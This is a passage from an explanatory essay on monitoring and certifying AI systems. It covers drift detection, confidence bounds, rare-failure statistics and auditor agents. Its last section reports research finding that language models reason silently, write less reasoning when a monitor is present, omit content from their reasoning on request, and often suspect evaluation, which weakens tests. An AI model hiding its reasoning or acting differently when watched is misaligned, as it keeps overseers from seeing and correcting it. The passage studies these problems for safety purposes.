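Drift2Act detected drift hardly any faster than the alarm alone, so the improvement came from how it responded to drift. On a second stream, which switched between photographs, sketches and other styles, it had one violation, compared with 63 for the alarm alone.

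If the average error in the window exceeds the threshold, the bound will also exceed it with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This guarantee requires uniform random sampling from that window, so it would not hold if users chose which cases to report. To certify an error rate below 20 per cent when 10 per cent of the sample is wrong, by Hoeffding's inequality, a single check needs about 150 labels, and repeated checks need more.

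The label delay weakens the guarantee in practice. When labels arrive 50 steps late, a bound based on them can describe only predictions that are at least 50 steps old. Detection within 20 steps must therefore rely on signals that need no labels, such as changes in the model's confidence, and the theorem does not cover those signals.

The fallback must also still work when the monitor raises the alarm. The car in the previous section travels 2 metres per step and needs 50 metres to stop on a wet road. If the monitor takes 20 steps to detect the wet surface, the car covers 40 metres in that time, so it must be at least 90 metres from the wall when the wet surface begins. A software agent may be easy to stop, but a fallback cannot recall a payment or email that the agent has already sent.

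### Rare failures

Counting failures avoids the question of whether V is a good guide to behaviour, but it takes a great deal of data. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 such trials, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. As with the self-driving car, a change to the model or its surroundings may also make the old trials irrelevant.

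The same arithmetic applies to noise. A shock with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each step, like the one that invalidated the proof in the previous section, has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 steps.

A sequential test can detect a raised failure rate, but only after some failures. Suppose a certificate bounds the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 trials and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A score that multiplies by 10 at each failure and shrinks by about 0.09 per cent at each success is a test supermartingale for the certified rate. It takes about 3,300 trials, and so about three failures, to reach 100. That many failures is acceptable for a spam filter but not for an aircraft. When a single failure is too many, the operator has to rely on earlier signs, such as V approaching its limit, and therefore on the argument that connects those signs to failure.

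OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change tasks and surroundings to provoke rare failures. This can find a failure much sooner than waiting for it to appear in ordinary use. Because the auditor chooses the situations, its results can disprove a claim that a failure never happens, but they do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Language models that suspect a test

All these estimates assume that the measured cases resemble the unmeasured ones. That assumption is becoming harder to defend for language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are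 weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is visible reasoning. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, the monitor lacks part of the state, just as the lorry's certificate lacked brake temperature.

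Monitoring can also change what it measures. The same report mentions OpenAI's finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI's researchers told them to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

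In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model with that rate always behaved well when it suspected a test, only 400 of 10,000 failure-free runs would be informative about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate in that condition would then be 0.75 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test without acting differently.

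The difference can also go the other way. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. The tests are less useful for estimating a model's absolute failure rate, because they can overestimate or underestimate it depending on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

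OpenAI has tried to reduce the difference by replaying real conversations with identifying details removed, and by having another model simulate software tools' responses. But inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models are better at spotting them. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
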